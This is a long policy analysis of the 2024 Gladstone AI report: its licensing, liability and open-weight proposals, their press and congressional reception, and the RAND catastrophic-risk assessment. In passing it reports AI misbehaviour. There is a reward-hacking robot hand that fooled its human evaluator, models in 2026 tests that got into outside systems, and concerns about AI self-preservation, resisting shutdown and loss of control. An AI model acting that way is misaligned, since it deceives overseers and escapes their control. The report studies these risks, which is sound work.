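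The plan acknowledged that if the trend continued, controlling AI through computing power might "ultimately become impractical," TIME reported. It suggested that the new agency consider blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this could hurt American companies and might not be feasible. Mowshowitz noted that the plan's examples of such research included FlashAttention, a technique that speeds up a core calculation in language models. He understood the reason for the proposal but thought it went too far. Blocking this research would have a large downside, because the same methods that help someone evade a limit also make ordinary AI cheaper.

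A legal limit on compute may also become outdated sooner because it gives companies a reason to get more out of the compute they are allowed. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* lists two other ways around a training threshold, which are training a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation) and letting a model do more computing when it answers a question. The institute concludes that any threshold will go out of date and that lawmakers should make it quick and easy to change.

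Changing the compute limit would be hard because there is pressure in both directions. The agency would have to lower it every year to keep stopping the same abilities, while companies would want it raised as bigger models became normal. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure as Gladstone's Tier 4 line, but there it triggers extra duties on the developer, so the EU can tolerate a limit that catches hundreds of models in a way that a ban could not.

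In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) questions whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating developers instead of models, with rules that might apply to any company that spends more than a certain sum on AI research each year. A company couldn't escape such rules by training more efficiently. But a thief with a stolen model or a small group using published methods would spend too little to be covered, and both were among Gladstone's main worries. LawAI still prefers compute thresholds for now, alongside other measures, because regulators can measure and verify compute.

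### Liability and emergency powers

The plan would have combined licensing with new legal penalties. Developers would have owed a duty of care to prevent accidental harm, keep their systems from breaking into other people's computers, and protect their models against theft and unauthorized use. Victims could have sued developers that failed in this duty. A developer unsure about the risk of a smaller model could have voluntarily entered Tier 3, accepting its stricter rules in return for some protection from liability. This is clever because a developer usually knows more about its model than the regulator does, and the option would have given the developer a reason to act on that knowledge.

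The plan proposed criminal penalties for the worst conduct, such as defying an order to stop. It would also have given the agency emergency powers to suspend a license, require precautions, or in the extreme case halt development across the industry. Companies could sue for their losses if the government later failed to justify the order. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to narrow the criminal offenses and disliked the framing of the emergency powers, but he thought the government should have some way to stop a company quickly.

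The plan called for a legal framework that would weigh catastrophic threats against the danger of "curtailing innovation," especially among small developers, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. But a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would have covered models of the size that OpenAI trained in 2020, which many smaller organizations could afford by 2024.

### Open-weight models

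The Gladstone report proposed "urgently" considering a ban on publishing powerful models' weights, the learned parameters that determine how a model behaves. This was the proposal its team expected to be unpopular. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the team had looked hard for an alternative but found none, because anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. He told VentureBeat that controls would allow developers to resume open releases once someone could measure how dangerous others could make a published model, which nobody yet knew how to do.

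The government's own study came to a more cautious conclusion a few months later. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, examined open-weight models in 2024. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* accepts much of Gladstone's reasoning. Restricting these models might make it harder to develop biological weapons and might stop rival countries from building on American models, but it would also reduce transparency. The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and only then decide whether to restrict the models.

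The two studies differed mainly over what to do while the evidence was incomplete. Gladstone was unwilling to wait for proof because a release cannot be undone. The NTIA gave more weight to the benefits that a premature ban would certainly destroy, but its approach depends on having the evidence before a dangerous model appears. Gladstone's ban would stay in place until someone found a test good enough to justify lifting it.

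The Trump administration went further in the other direction. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* encouraged open-weight models as a way to spread American technology and values, and let developers decide whether to publish them.

In January 2025, the Biden administration created the first export control on model weights, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But as *The Open Weight Paradox* points out, the rule exempted weights that a developer had already published. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The First Amendment may protect the publication of weights, since American courts have treated some computer code as speech, but legal opinion is divided on whether weights count as speech.

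Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was sympathetic to the worry about open models but raised a practical objection with TIME: "Would that just mean that the open source community would move to Europe?" American law would have limited reach over developers there.

Events in June 2026 partly tested Allen's point. One day after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. Lawfare describes this and two other foreign releases as responses to the American restrictions, but that can be true only of their timing and marketing, because nobody trains such a model overnight. Z.ai already had the model ready, which supports Allen more strongly than a quick reaction would have. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, from a think tank that favors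 free markets, reports that GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. By 2026, an American ban on publishing weights would not have kept attackers from getting near-frontier models. It might have done more in 2024, when the best open models came from American companies.

Ben Brooks, the former head of public policy at Stability AI, which is known for its open image generator, was one of the few critics to read the whole plan when it came out. Harris said his own correction about the numbers answered most of Brooks's commentary, but it does not answer Brooks's broader position. In *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source*, Brooks (2025) argues that keeping the best models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create a "new form of digital feudalism," in which everyone depends on a few companies. Brooks's former employer stood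 to lose from the proposed ban, but the concern about concentrated power doesn't depend on his motives, and licensing alone would not address it.

There are options between a ban and no rules. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should have the same duty to reduce foreseeable risks as everyone else. This would be much easier to enact than Gladstone's proposal, but it would not stop someone from removing the safeguards after publication, which is the problem that led Gladstone to suggest a ban.

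### Politics, competition and capture

Allen also told TIME that the United States was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs. American policy at the time was to require more information about training runs above a compute threshold, and he expected that to continue unless an outside shock changed it. Mowshowitz replied that a year or two earlier, Allen would probably have called even a reporting threshold very unlikely, and that more shocks were coming. Allen has so far been right about the ban, but he was predicting what politicians would do, not assessing whether a ban would work.

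One substantive objection to the plan concerns competitiveness. Hot Air's *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels* (2024), from a conservative commentary site, argued that China and Russia would ignore any limits if they thought AI gave them an advantage, so the United States would only be holding itself back. The plan already included three responses to this objection: that its rules would not affect most American AI work, that some loss of speed is justified to avoid imposing the risk of a catastrophe on everyone else, and that better security would help protect the American lead from theft.

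The security argument is the most persuasive, since it holds whether or not AGI is near. The claim that the rules were narrow depends entirely on the thresholds. Mowshowitz, who supported the general approach, thought the example thresholds would "gravely harm" American competitiveness and drive development overseas, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries rather than China. He expected his own higher thresholds to have little effect on anyone except developers of the very largest models.

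He also faulted the plan for omitting what he considered the best arguments against regulation: governments often regulate badly, Congress rarely passes the rules that experts designed, and established companies learn to use the resulting rules against newcomers. Hot Air made a cruder version of the first argument, doubting that a new federal agency had ever solved much.

Gladstone's design risked **regulatory capture**, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. FAISA would have needed experts who understood frontier models, and most of them worked for the companies it would license. A ban set just above GPT-4 would also have let OpenAI and Google keep the best legal models while preventing competitors from building better ones. One could object that the strictest rules would have fallen on those same companies, which would have lost the right to build their next product.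 They would have been unlikely to welcome the law at first, but once it was in force they would have had both the motive and the staff to shape how the agency applied it.

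## How did the Gladstone report reach the public and Congress?

The Gladstone report made headlines within hours of its release on March 11, 2024, but it had little visible effect on Congress. Legislators proposed some rules for frontier AI that resemble parts of the report's plan, in one case only five weeks later. But most of the shared ideas were already circulating in Washington, and those legislators did not mention Gladstone when they listed their evidence.

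### An exclusive and a companion piece

TIME had obtained the report in advance and published its exclusive at 9 a.m. Washington time. The reporter, Billy Perrigo, applied the phrase "extinction-level threat" only to the worst case in his opening sentence, but the headline used the phrase without that qualification.

Perrigo's article was mostly about the proposals. The one outside expert in it, Greg Allen, worked from a summary that TIME had given him and commented on whether the government would adopt the plan and whether a ban on open models would work. So the first people to read about the report got no independent judgment of its evidence.

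A second TIME article that morning covered the AI company employees who had confided in Gladstone. Edouard Harris told the magazine that insiders compared their work to Russian roulette, with the company pulling the trigger again each time a new model causes no disaster. The comparison shows why a good record so far is poor reassurance, but it also implies a fixed and fairly high chance of disaster with each model, and nobody has measured that chance. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME's questions. Both articles invited other AI company employees to contact Perrigo confidentially, so the publicity could bring forward more witnesses like Gladstone's.

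The second article also showed that Gladstone disagreed with the administration that had paid for its work. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had directed NIST to set rigorous standards for testing AI systems before release. The Gladstone report advised regulators not to rely heavily on such tests, on the grounds that they are easy to manipulate.

The State Department didn't answer TIME's questions, but a department official confirmed to CNN's Egan that it had commissioned the report, and stressed that the report did not represent the government's views. A White House spokesperson, Robyn Patterson, praised the executive order and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation on AI risk. She neither endorsed nor rejected the plan, so the administration took no position on a training ban.

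Egan presented the report alongside other warnings, including a survey in which 42% of chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The executives were giving their opinions, which don't confirm what Gladstone's sources said about conditions inside AI companies, though citing the survey makes the report look like part of a growing consensus.

### Whose warning was it?

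Most outlets described the authorship accurately. In their headlines, TIME called the report "government-commissioned" and CNN called it "State Dept.-commissioned". WORLD named the Biden administration as the client. All three mentioned the client before the author, so someone who only skims headlines may remember only the client. Hot Air called it a "Govt. Report" in its headline but credited Gladstone in the text. TweakTown, a technology news site, went further and called it "the US State Department report". It also wrote that the report "involved" more than 200 experts, which makes the people Gladstone interviewed sound like contributors.

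Hot Air made a different mistake about the report's origins, writing that the government commissioned it when officials first took a serious interest in AI. The NSCAI, an official commission, had finished two years of work on AI more than a year before the State Department hired Gladstone, and had come to very different conclusions about what to fear. Few readers who first learned of the subject from these stories would have learned about the commission's work or its conclusions.

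Accounts of the report dropped its qualifications sooner than its author's name. On the first day, the Future of Life Institute said on X that the report had "identified" national security risks "including" an extinction-level threat, and Common Dreams reproduced the post. The post presented Gladstone's possible worst case as a finding. About a week later, Krietzberg wrote that AI could pose such a threat if it remained unregulated. That is closer to what Gladstone argued, but it still leaves out how unlikely the worst case might be.

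The State Department's name made the Gladstone report news. A paper on human extinction from a four-person company would probably have attracted little notice otherwise. Gladstone benefited from the connection, even though the disclaimer on the report's first page was meant to limit it. Gladstone can't be blamed for other people's headlines, but either the company or someone else with access to the report chose to give the story to a magazine in advance, which tends to favor the most dramatic sentence.

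### A super PAC on the same day

Mark Beall, the third author, had left Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC he launched on the day the report came out. A super PAC may raise unlimited sums to influence elections but may not give the money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. According to TIME, the group wanted to make AI safety "a key issue in the 2024 elections" and get a law passed by the end of that year. It hoped to raise millions of dollars and did not disclose what donors had already promised.

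Beall was free to campaign for his beliefs once he had left the company, and there is no sign that the State Department's money went to the PAC. But because of the timing, publicity for the publicly funded study also promoted a private fundraising drive. The public record does not show when he decided to start the PAC. If he was already planning it while he helped write the recommendations, he had a reason to prefer proposals that would work in a campaign, whereas a later decision would show only that he took his own conclusions seriously.

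The choice of a super PAC also weakened the report's authority by letting legislators who disliked the plan treat it as campaign material. A contractor study has some authority because its authors are supposed to be advising an agency rather than trying to win an election.

Congress passed no AI safety law of the kind Beall wanted in 2024.

### A shorter guide for legislators

On June 6, Gladstone AI released a policy guide for Congress, which condensed the action plan and was the first in a planned series of briefings. The plan had left Congress's part until later, but the company now told legislators that they urgently needed to strengthen licensing, liability and whistleblower protections.

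Gladstone wanted liability rules for accidents, reckless development and deliberate misuse. A company that causes an accident despite reasonable care might owe compensation, while a person who knowingly uses a model in an attack is already committing a crime. Reckless development is the hardest to legislate because lawmakers would have to define what a careful developer does, and by Gladstone's own account nobody knows how to show that a powerful model is safe.

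The whistleblower proposal followed from how Gladstone had gathered its evidence. Many of its sources feared the consequences of speaking openly, and a law protecting them could allow them to give the named, checkable testimony that the report lacked. The proposal was also the easiest of the requests to grant, because it needed no new agency and members of Congress could support it without accepting the forecasts about AGI.

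Gladstone also asked for open hearings on licensing and liability, where legislators would discuss the limits of existing safety tests. The request was modest and sensible, since a hearing would have let members question the authors and the companies about the anonymous claims.

In the announcement, Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, said that the Gladstone team had briefed the department's leaders on advanced AI before ChatGPT appeared. The announcement quoted no members of Congress. The company also said that the guide would show how its recommendations matched legislative proposals already in circulation. This is a common way to win allies, but it makes it harder to tell later who influenced whom.

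The Harris brothers also kept talking to the press and appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, which probably reached far more people than the report did. Three days after the guide came out, The Washington Times (2024) published more stories from Gladstone's sources. One was about people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Another was about a company security official who seemed not to understand the risk of Chinese espionage. An insider had told Edouard Harris about a conversation with the official, and Harris told the newspaper. The story may be true, but Harris's account was secondhand, and the official had no chance to respond.

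### Looking for the report in the record

A general web search turns up no speech, letter or bill in which a member of Congress cites the Gladstone report. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because a citation may well exist in hearing transcripts or the Congressional Record, which such searches cover poorly. Members also submit many documents for the record that nobody reads aloud.

Even a citation would not prove much. Legislators often quote a study to support something they had already decided, and they also take ideas from briefings without naming the source. Similar content is even harder to interpret, because several groups were proposing licenses and compute thresholds at the time. Stronger evidence of influence would be a draft that changed after a briefing, or a sponsor who said where an idea came from. There is evidence like this for the NSCAI, which wrote draft bills that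 its House sponsors openly said they were using. No comparable evidence has emerged for Gladstone.

The best test of the Gladstone report's reach in Congress is a letter that four senators sent on April 16, 2024, five weeks after the report's launch (U.S. Senate, 2024). Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, proposed federal oversight of frontier AI to prevent catastrophic attacks. They did not cite the Gladstone report, though they listed official bodies that had warned of such dangers, including the NSCAI. For the State Department's view, they cited a 2023 report by the International Security Advisory Board, which advises the department.

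The senators' staff seem to have gathered most of their evidence before the Gladstone report was public, which may be why they left it out. Many of their footnotes list February 2024 as the date they last consulted the source. They could still have added the much-publicized study in the five weeks after its release, but they may have seen no need for it or thought that such a controversial plan would not help them.

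The senators' proposal does resemble Gladstone's, though it is much milder.

| | Gladstone plan | Senators' framework |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Weaponization and loss of control | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons |
| Models covered | Set by the new agency; the examples start at 10²³ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, and either general-purpose or built for a sensitive field such as bioengineering |
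| Before training | Permission, with a ban above an upper limit | Notice to the overseer, plus safeguards and cybersecurity |
| Before release | Permission | An evaluation and a license |
| Open-weight models | Urgent consideration of a ban | Allowed if the risk is low |
| Overseer | A new agency | A new agency, the Commerce or Energy Department, or a joint body |

The senators acknowledged taking their compute threshold from Biden's executive order. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it was ten times higher than the level at which Gladstone's example would have banned training, so it probably covered no model then on sale. The senators also differed from Gladstone on when to require a license. Under their framework, a company could train any model after giving notice and would need approval only to release it. That makes sense if the danger is a terrorist with access to a finished model, but it offers little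 protection against a system that escapes or misbehaves before release, which was half of what worried Gladstone.

MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) makes the same criticism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about loss of control, praised the framework but urged the senators to add the dangers of systems that people cannot control, even when their users mean well. Leaving that half out would have been odd if the senators had been working from the Gladstone report. More likely, they drew their own proposal from the executive order, the 2023 hearings and the official warnings about weapons.

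### The Senate roadmap and the House report

Romney and his colleagues had addressed their letter to Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and the three other senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. These four had spent months hearing from executives, researchers and civil society groups, and they published a roadmap for AI legislation in May 2024. It listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that had led them to form the group. They had held a session on guarding against such scenarios in December 2023, three months before Gladstone launched its report.

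They did little with it. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), the roadmap and its supporting material mentioned existential risk just once, in a remark that some participants in a briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic. That count is debatable, given the reference to doomsday scenarios. The group did not propose licenses or a limit on training. It left the subject to the Senate's committees, whose tasks included considering when developers should have to test a model before releasing it.

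In the roadmap, Schumer's group endorsed the NSCAI's target of at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and named the commission as the source, but Congress did not provide the money.

Industry opposition partly explains the silence on licensing. An IBM executive had told one of Schumer's briefings that AI was not an existential risk and that the country did not need a licensing regime, Roll Call reported. IBM wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for the harm they caused. Gladstone wanted liability too, but in addition to licenses. Lawsuits work well when a company can afford to pay for the harm and there is someone left to sue. Anyone who believes AI could cause catastrophes that meet neither condition will find liability alone inadequate, but skeptics will see licensing as a needless expense. IBM also had commercial reasons for its view. It promoted itself as a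 supporter of open-source AI, and it and its subsidiaries spent $5.6 million lobbying on AI and other matters in 2023.

Other experts independently made Gladstone's case for acting early. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, argued that because AI moves so much faster than legislation, rules written after the first disaster would come too late. Romney agreed, but told Roll Call in June that a law was unlikely that year because Congress moves "as slow as molasses."

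A bipartisan House task force was working on its own study. Its co-chair Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a degree in computer science, had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In June 2024 he said the members were looking at how AI might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, but were "still gathering data."

The task force's report, published that December, has fifteen subject chapters, on topics from agriculture to privacy. They include chapters on national security and on open and closed AI systems, but none is devoted to catastrophic risk. The members found only limited evidence for restricting open models. Gladstone had proposed considering an urgent ban despite the same lack of evidence, and the task force did not take that advice.

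Legislators later cited the task force report formally in a hearing record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which reprints an excerpt alongside letters and articles from outside groups. Members used the part of the report relevant to a debate they were already having, about whether federal law should override state AI laws.

### Bills on licensing and testing

Licensing had reached the Senate before Gladstone published its report in March 2024. In 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that developers of advanced AI models register with a federal agency, which could audit the models and issue licenses. The Harris brothers had been briefing officials since 2021, though, so their arguments may have reached some legislators indirectly before the report came out.

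The four senators turned their April framework into a bill at the end of 2024, with Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, announced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The senators had added radiological weapons to their list of dangers, but they still focused on what hostile people might do with AI. The bill's title presented safety as a way to stay ahead of other countries.

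Benton Institute's *Sens. Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation* (2024) listed the announcement on December 20, two weeks before that Congress ended, when the bill died and Romney retired. Nobody could have expected the bill to pass that late, but senators sometimes introduce one at that point to leave a text for others to use later.

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has taken up the danger that the senators left out. His *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* describes a NIST program to find ways to detect and prevent self-preservation, self-replication and independent goals in AI systems. This is close to Gladstone's warning that a capable system might resist being switched off. But the bill would fund research and monitoring without requiring a license, and researchers had written about self-preservation in AI for years before Gladstone did. Sherman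 also wants to prevent self-awareness, but Gladstone's argument did not depend on it, because a system can avoid shutdown in pursuit of a goal without being aware of anything.

By 2026 many more members were talking about catastrophe. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a House subcommittee roundtable that April at which each member present voiced fears about AI. One member worried about federal employees giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about AI-made pornography using real people's likenesses, and a third that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. Only the last fear is about controlling AI, and it is nearly the reverse of the control problem Gladstone described, because the system's moral limits would be too strict.

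That summer, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, said he was working on a bill about AI's "catastrophic risks" with his fellow Republican John Thune, the majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to the reporter Courtney Rozen. Thune said in late July that he had been working on the bill for some time, but he didn't say when the text would be ready. In September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation," according to a Punchbowl News report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

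Rozen connects the calls for regulation to incidents in which AI models being tested got into outside systems. Allen said in 2024 that only an outside shock was likely to change American policy on large training runs. The calls look much more like a response to such a shock than a late response to a two-year-old study, since the news in the summer of 2026 was enough to alarm a legislator without the report.

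### Mark Beall returns to Congress

The clearest link between the Gladstone report and Congress is Beall, one of its authors, who by 2025 was president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In a talk that May, published as Beall (2025), *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he argued that a cultural divide between Silicon Valley and Washington had left legislators unprepared for AGI, and that they might have only three years to act. If he was right, more than a year of publicity and briefings had not prepared legislators as he and his co-authors had hoped.

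A month later, Beall testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which studies competition with China. In the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the chairman, John Moolenaar, introduces him as a co-founder of Gladstone AI. Neither Beall's opening statement nor his written testimony mentions the Gladstone report.

Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was an ordinary contest with China for commercial and military advantage, which he said America should try to win through faster AI adoption and deregulation. The other was toward artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, and he saw humanity as racing against time. He recommended that the government protect American technology from theft, promote its use, and prepare for systems that nobody could control.

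Beall's written statement was more alarming than his opening remarks. In writing, Beall (2025) said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the country might need a treaty. He used neither phrase in his opening remarks, where he spoke instead of a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. He also dropped the word "existential" from the written warning of an "existential crisis." He may have been shortening his remarks, or he may have judged that a committee set up to confront China would dislike talk of a treaty.

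Beall also made a request that was not in the written text, urging Congress to set up a classified program to test AI systems for "loss of control risk and weaponization risk," the two categories of the Gladstone report. Developers could not train a model on secret questions, so a classified government test would avoid one of the faults the report had found in company testing. It could still miss a dangerous ability. Jack Clark of Anthropic, another witness, also asked for more federal testing, but through an existing center at NIST. In his opening statement, Beall did not ask for licenses or a limit on training, the measures that had made his 2024 report controversial.

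When a member asked whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, Beall replied that federal guardrails overriding state laws would be best. He compared AI to nuclear power, making an argument for regulation that a member worried about competition could accept. He thought weak early oversight of nuclear power had allowed an accident, which then led to regulation so heavy that the country lost much of the industry's benefit.

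Some members were receptive. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter article about the hearing, quotes Representative Jill Tokuda telling Beall that his testimony showed superintelligence to be one of the largest existential threats. Tokuda was citing an author of the Gladstone report, but for his 2025 testimony to her committee rather than for the report.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, announced at the same hearing that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Beall's testimony did not prompt the announcement, because Krishnamoorthi made it in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. He illustrated the danger with a clip from *The Matrix* and a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted a bunker. He may have spoken to Beall or read the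 Gladstone report beforehand, but he gave no sign of it, and the film and the bunker story were enough to explain his concern.

### From limiting AI to building it

The Harris brothers stayed at Gladstone and published a second long report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, without Beall in April 2025 (Harris and Harris, 2025). They asked how the government could run or support a national project to build superintelligence. They spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former government hackers, constitutional lawyers and data center designers. They also visited data centers with former special forces soldiers to look for weaknesses.

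The brothers warned that a project built with existing equipment could be open to Chinese spying and sabotage from the start. American data centers depend on Chinese components, and replacing those components would take years. The brothers did not see this as a reason to give up on a project, because precautions were available, despite difficult trade-offs. They wrote that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated the companies themselves. They wanted the government to consider starting on a secure data center within months, before anyone could be sure that superintelligence was near, because adding security at the end would be too late. They also wanted operations to disrupt rival projects abroad, and a chain of command modeled on the one for nuclear weapons so that no single person could control the system.

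This is a striking change from the 2024 plan, which treated the race to build more capable systems as dangerous and proposed an upper limit on training. In 2025 the brothers wrote that the race was "already on" and that the government had to balance control of the technology with "an imperative for speed." They repeated their warning that people might be unable to control superintelligence at all. They seem to have decided that an American limit was no longer realistic, or that it would only help China. A skeptic could reply that if nobody can control the result, it matters little which country builds it first, and that a secret national project would be harder for outsiders to stop.

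The new report makes a stronger claim about model theft than the old one. In 2024 Gladstone wrote that foreign attempts to steal models would probably succeed, if they had not already. In 2025 the brothers wrote that, according to insiders they had interviewed for the earlier study, foreign states were regularly stealing the parameters of leading models. They cited public reports of cases including a former Google engineer's theft of trade secrets and attempts to trick OpenAI employees with fraudulent emails. These cases are good evidence that foreign spies and thieves were interested in American AI, but none is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's parameters.

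The brothers say that most frontier companies have improved their security somewhat since the 2024 report. They may well be right, but the timing alone doesn't show that the report caused the improvement. Companies also had their own reasons to protect products that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars.

Harris and Harris write that they spoke to dozens of congressional offices to find out which policies legislators would currently consider and how far opinion would have to move. Such conversations can also spread ideas, though that was not their stated purpose. A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, told them that if legislators knew how compromised one company might be, many would want "to shut this all down." Harris and Harris explain that he meant moving the most sensitive research out of such companies. His remark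 implies that legislators still did not know, although Gladstone had been publicizing the companies' weak security for about a year.

The brothers used the press much as before. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* was again a TIME exclusive. The brothers told him that an unredacted version had circulated inside the Trump White House in the weeks before. If true, this was a more direct way to reach policymakers than any hearing. The public version is redacted, so outsiders cannot check everything that officials may have read.

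The confusion over authorship also returned when Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch'*, a summary of Perrigo's article, called the new study "government-sponsored." The study's executive summary and introduction name no government sponsor and present the work as the team's own investigation. The label probably carried over from the 2024 report, which the State Department did pay for.

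## What have other official studies found about AI and catastrophe?

Other parts of the government besides the State Department also paid for studies of AI and catastrophe. The Department of Homeland Security hired researchers to compare AI with five other threats to civilization, and wrote its own report on AI and weapons of mass destruction. The Defense Department funded a scientific review of AI in biology, and Congress created a commission on biotechnology. Most of these studies were less alarming than Gladstone's. They predicted that AI would make existing dangers worse but had too little evidence to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe. They also judged that the difficulty of physically making a biological weapon still gave the public some protection. Newer evidence supports that reassurance about novices but weakens it about experts and the design of viruses.

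### AI beside asteroids and nuclear war

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, part of the defense law it passed at the end of 2022, Congress ordered a study of the existential and global catastrophic risks of the next 30 years, and made the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for coordinating it. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the act's definitions. An existential risk is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, while a global catastrophic risk need only "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide.

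The department gave the work to a research center that RAND runs for it under contract. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines two of the routes to Congress, because the law required the assessment from an agency and a contractor wrote it. It carries the usual mild disclaimer rather than a blunt one like Gladstone's. The acknowledgments list Jason Matheny, a former NSCAI commissioner who was by then at RAND, among the people who gave advice.

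Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about all six hazards and got very different kinds of answer.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modeling | Increasing, but see below |
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km across hits every 10 million years or so | Geologic record, astronomical observations | Constant or decreasing |
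| Supervolcanoes | About one supereruption every 15,000 years | Clear proof that they happen, less on global effects | Constant |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood | Increasing |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones | Increasing |

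The entry for AI in the last column is doubtful. Willis and colleagues mark the risk as increasing in their table of trends, but they write in the text that there is too much uncertainty to judge with any confidence how the risk will change.

They counted four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health or control over one's surroundings. They reasoned that an event that killed relatively few people could still be a catastrophe if it brought civil society to a halt. Much of what they feared from AI was harm other than deaths.

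### Why RAND gave no probability

Analysts often calculate a risk by multiplying the chance of an event by its consequences. They can do this for supervolcanoes because geologists can count past eruptions. The assessment puts the chance of a supereruption at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about 0.2% over the 30 years Congress asked about (1 − (1 − 0.000067)³⁰). AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so analysts have no similar record for it.

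Analysts sometimes fill such a gap by questioning experts in a structured way. Willis and colleagues doubted this would help with a risk so new, because the experts would have little evidence either. They also thought ranking the six hazards by probability would mislead more than inform, since an estimate based on craters and a guess about future software are different kinds of knowledge.

Willis and colleagues reported that the typical machine learning researcher surveyed in 2022 gave a 5% chance of disaster. A 2016 survey had found the same figure, and a similar survey in 2019 found 2%. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. Willis and colleagues presented these figures as a record of opinion in the field, which is more careful than how Gladstone's figure of 4% to 20% was treated.

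Their alternative was to describe each hazard as a chain of events and ask how well scientists understand each link. Officials can then see where they could intervene, and it is a sensible way to study something without precedent. But it doesn't settle how Congress should divide money among six hazards. A legislator who votes more money for asteroid defense than for AI safety is implicitly judging the likelihood and consequences of each hazard.

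### Fuel for other dangers

Willis and colleagues thought AI differed from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. They compared it to gasoline poured on a fire because it makes other dangers worse, mainly those that people cause.

This could happen in two ways. Someone could use AI to plan an attack, or a system in an important role could pursue something other than what people wanted. To illustrate the second, they describe a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by rewarding it whenever a human watching through a camera thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing and earned the same reward.

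They considered a system launching weapons by itself the least likely nuclear war scenario. They thought it much more likely that faulty software would falsely signal an attack and leaders would retaliate. The NSCAI had hoped AI would eliminate such false alarms. A government might also trust its sensors and software so much that it believed it could destroy an enemy's whole arsenal in a first strike.

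On pandemics, they cited a 2022 experiment in which scientists took drug-discovery software and rewarded it for toxicity instead of penalizing it. The software proposed new molecules for chemical weapons. One of the scientists said that others could easily repeat the work, but that making a molecule was a separate and harder step. They also worried about AI in power grids and water plants. According to GAO, the responsible agencies' assessments of those risks were incomplete.

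None of this requires an AI more capable than people. Even so, Willis and colleagues found "inadequate evidence" that these added dangers would lead to a global catastrophe within the 30 years.

They were most skeptical about AI taking control from humanity, the subject of half of Gladstone's argument. They described such scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles," called the likelihood over a century unknowable, and saw "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years.

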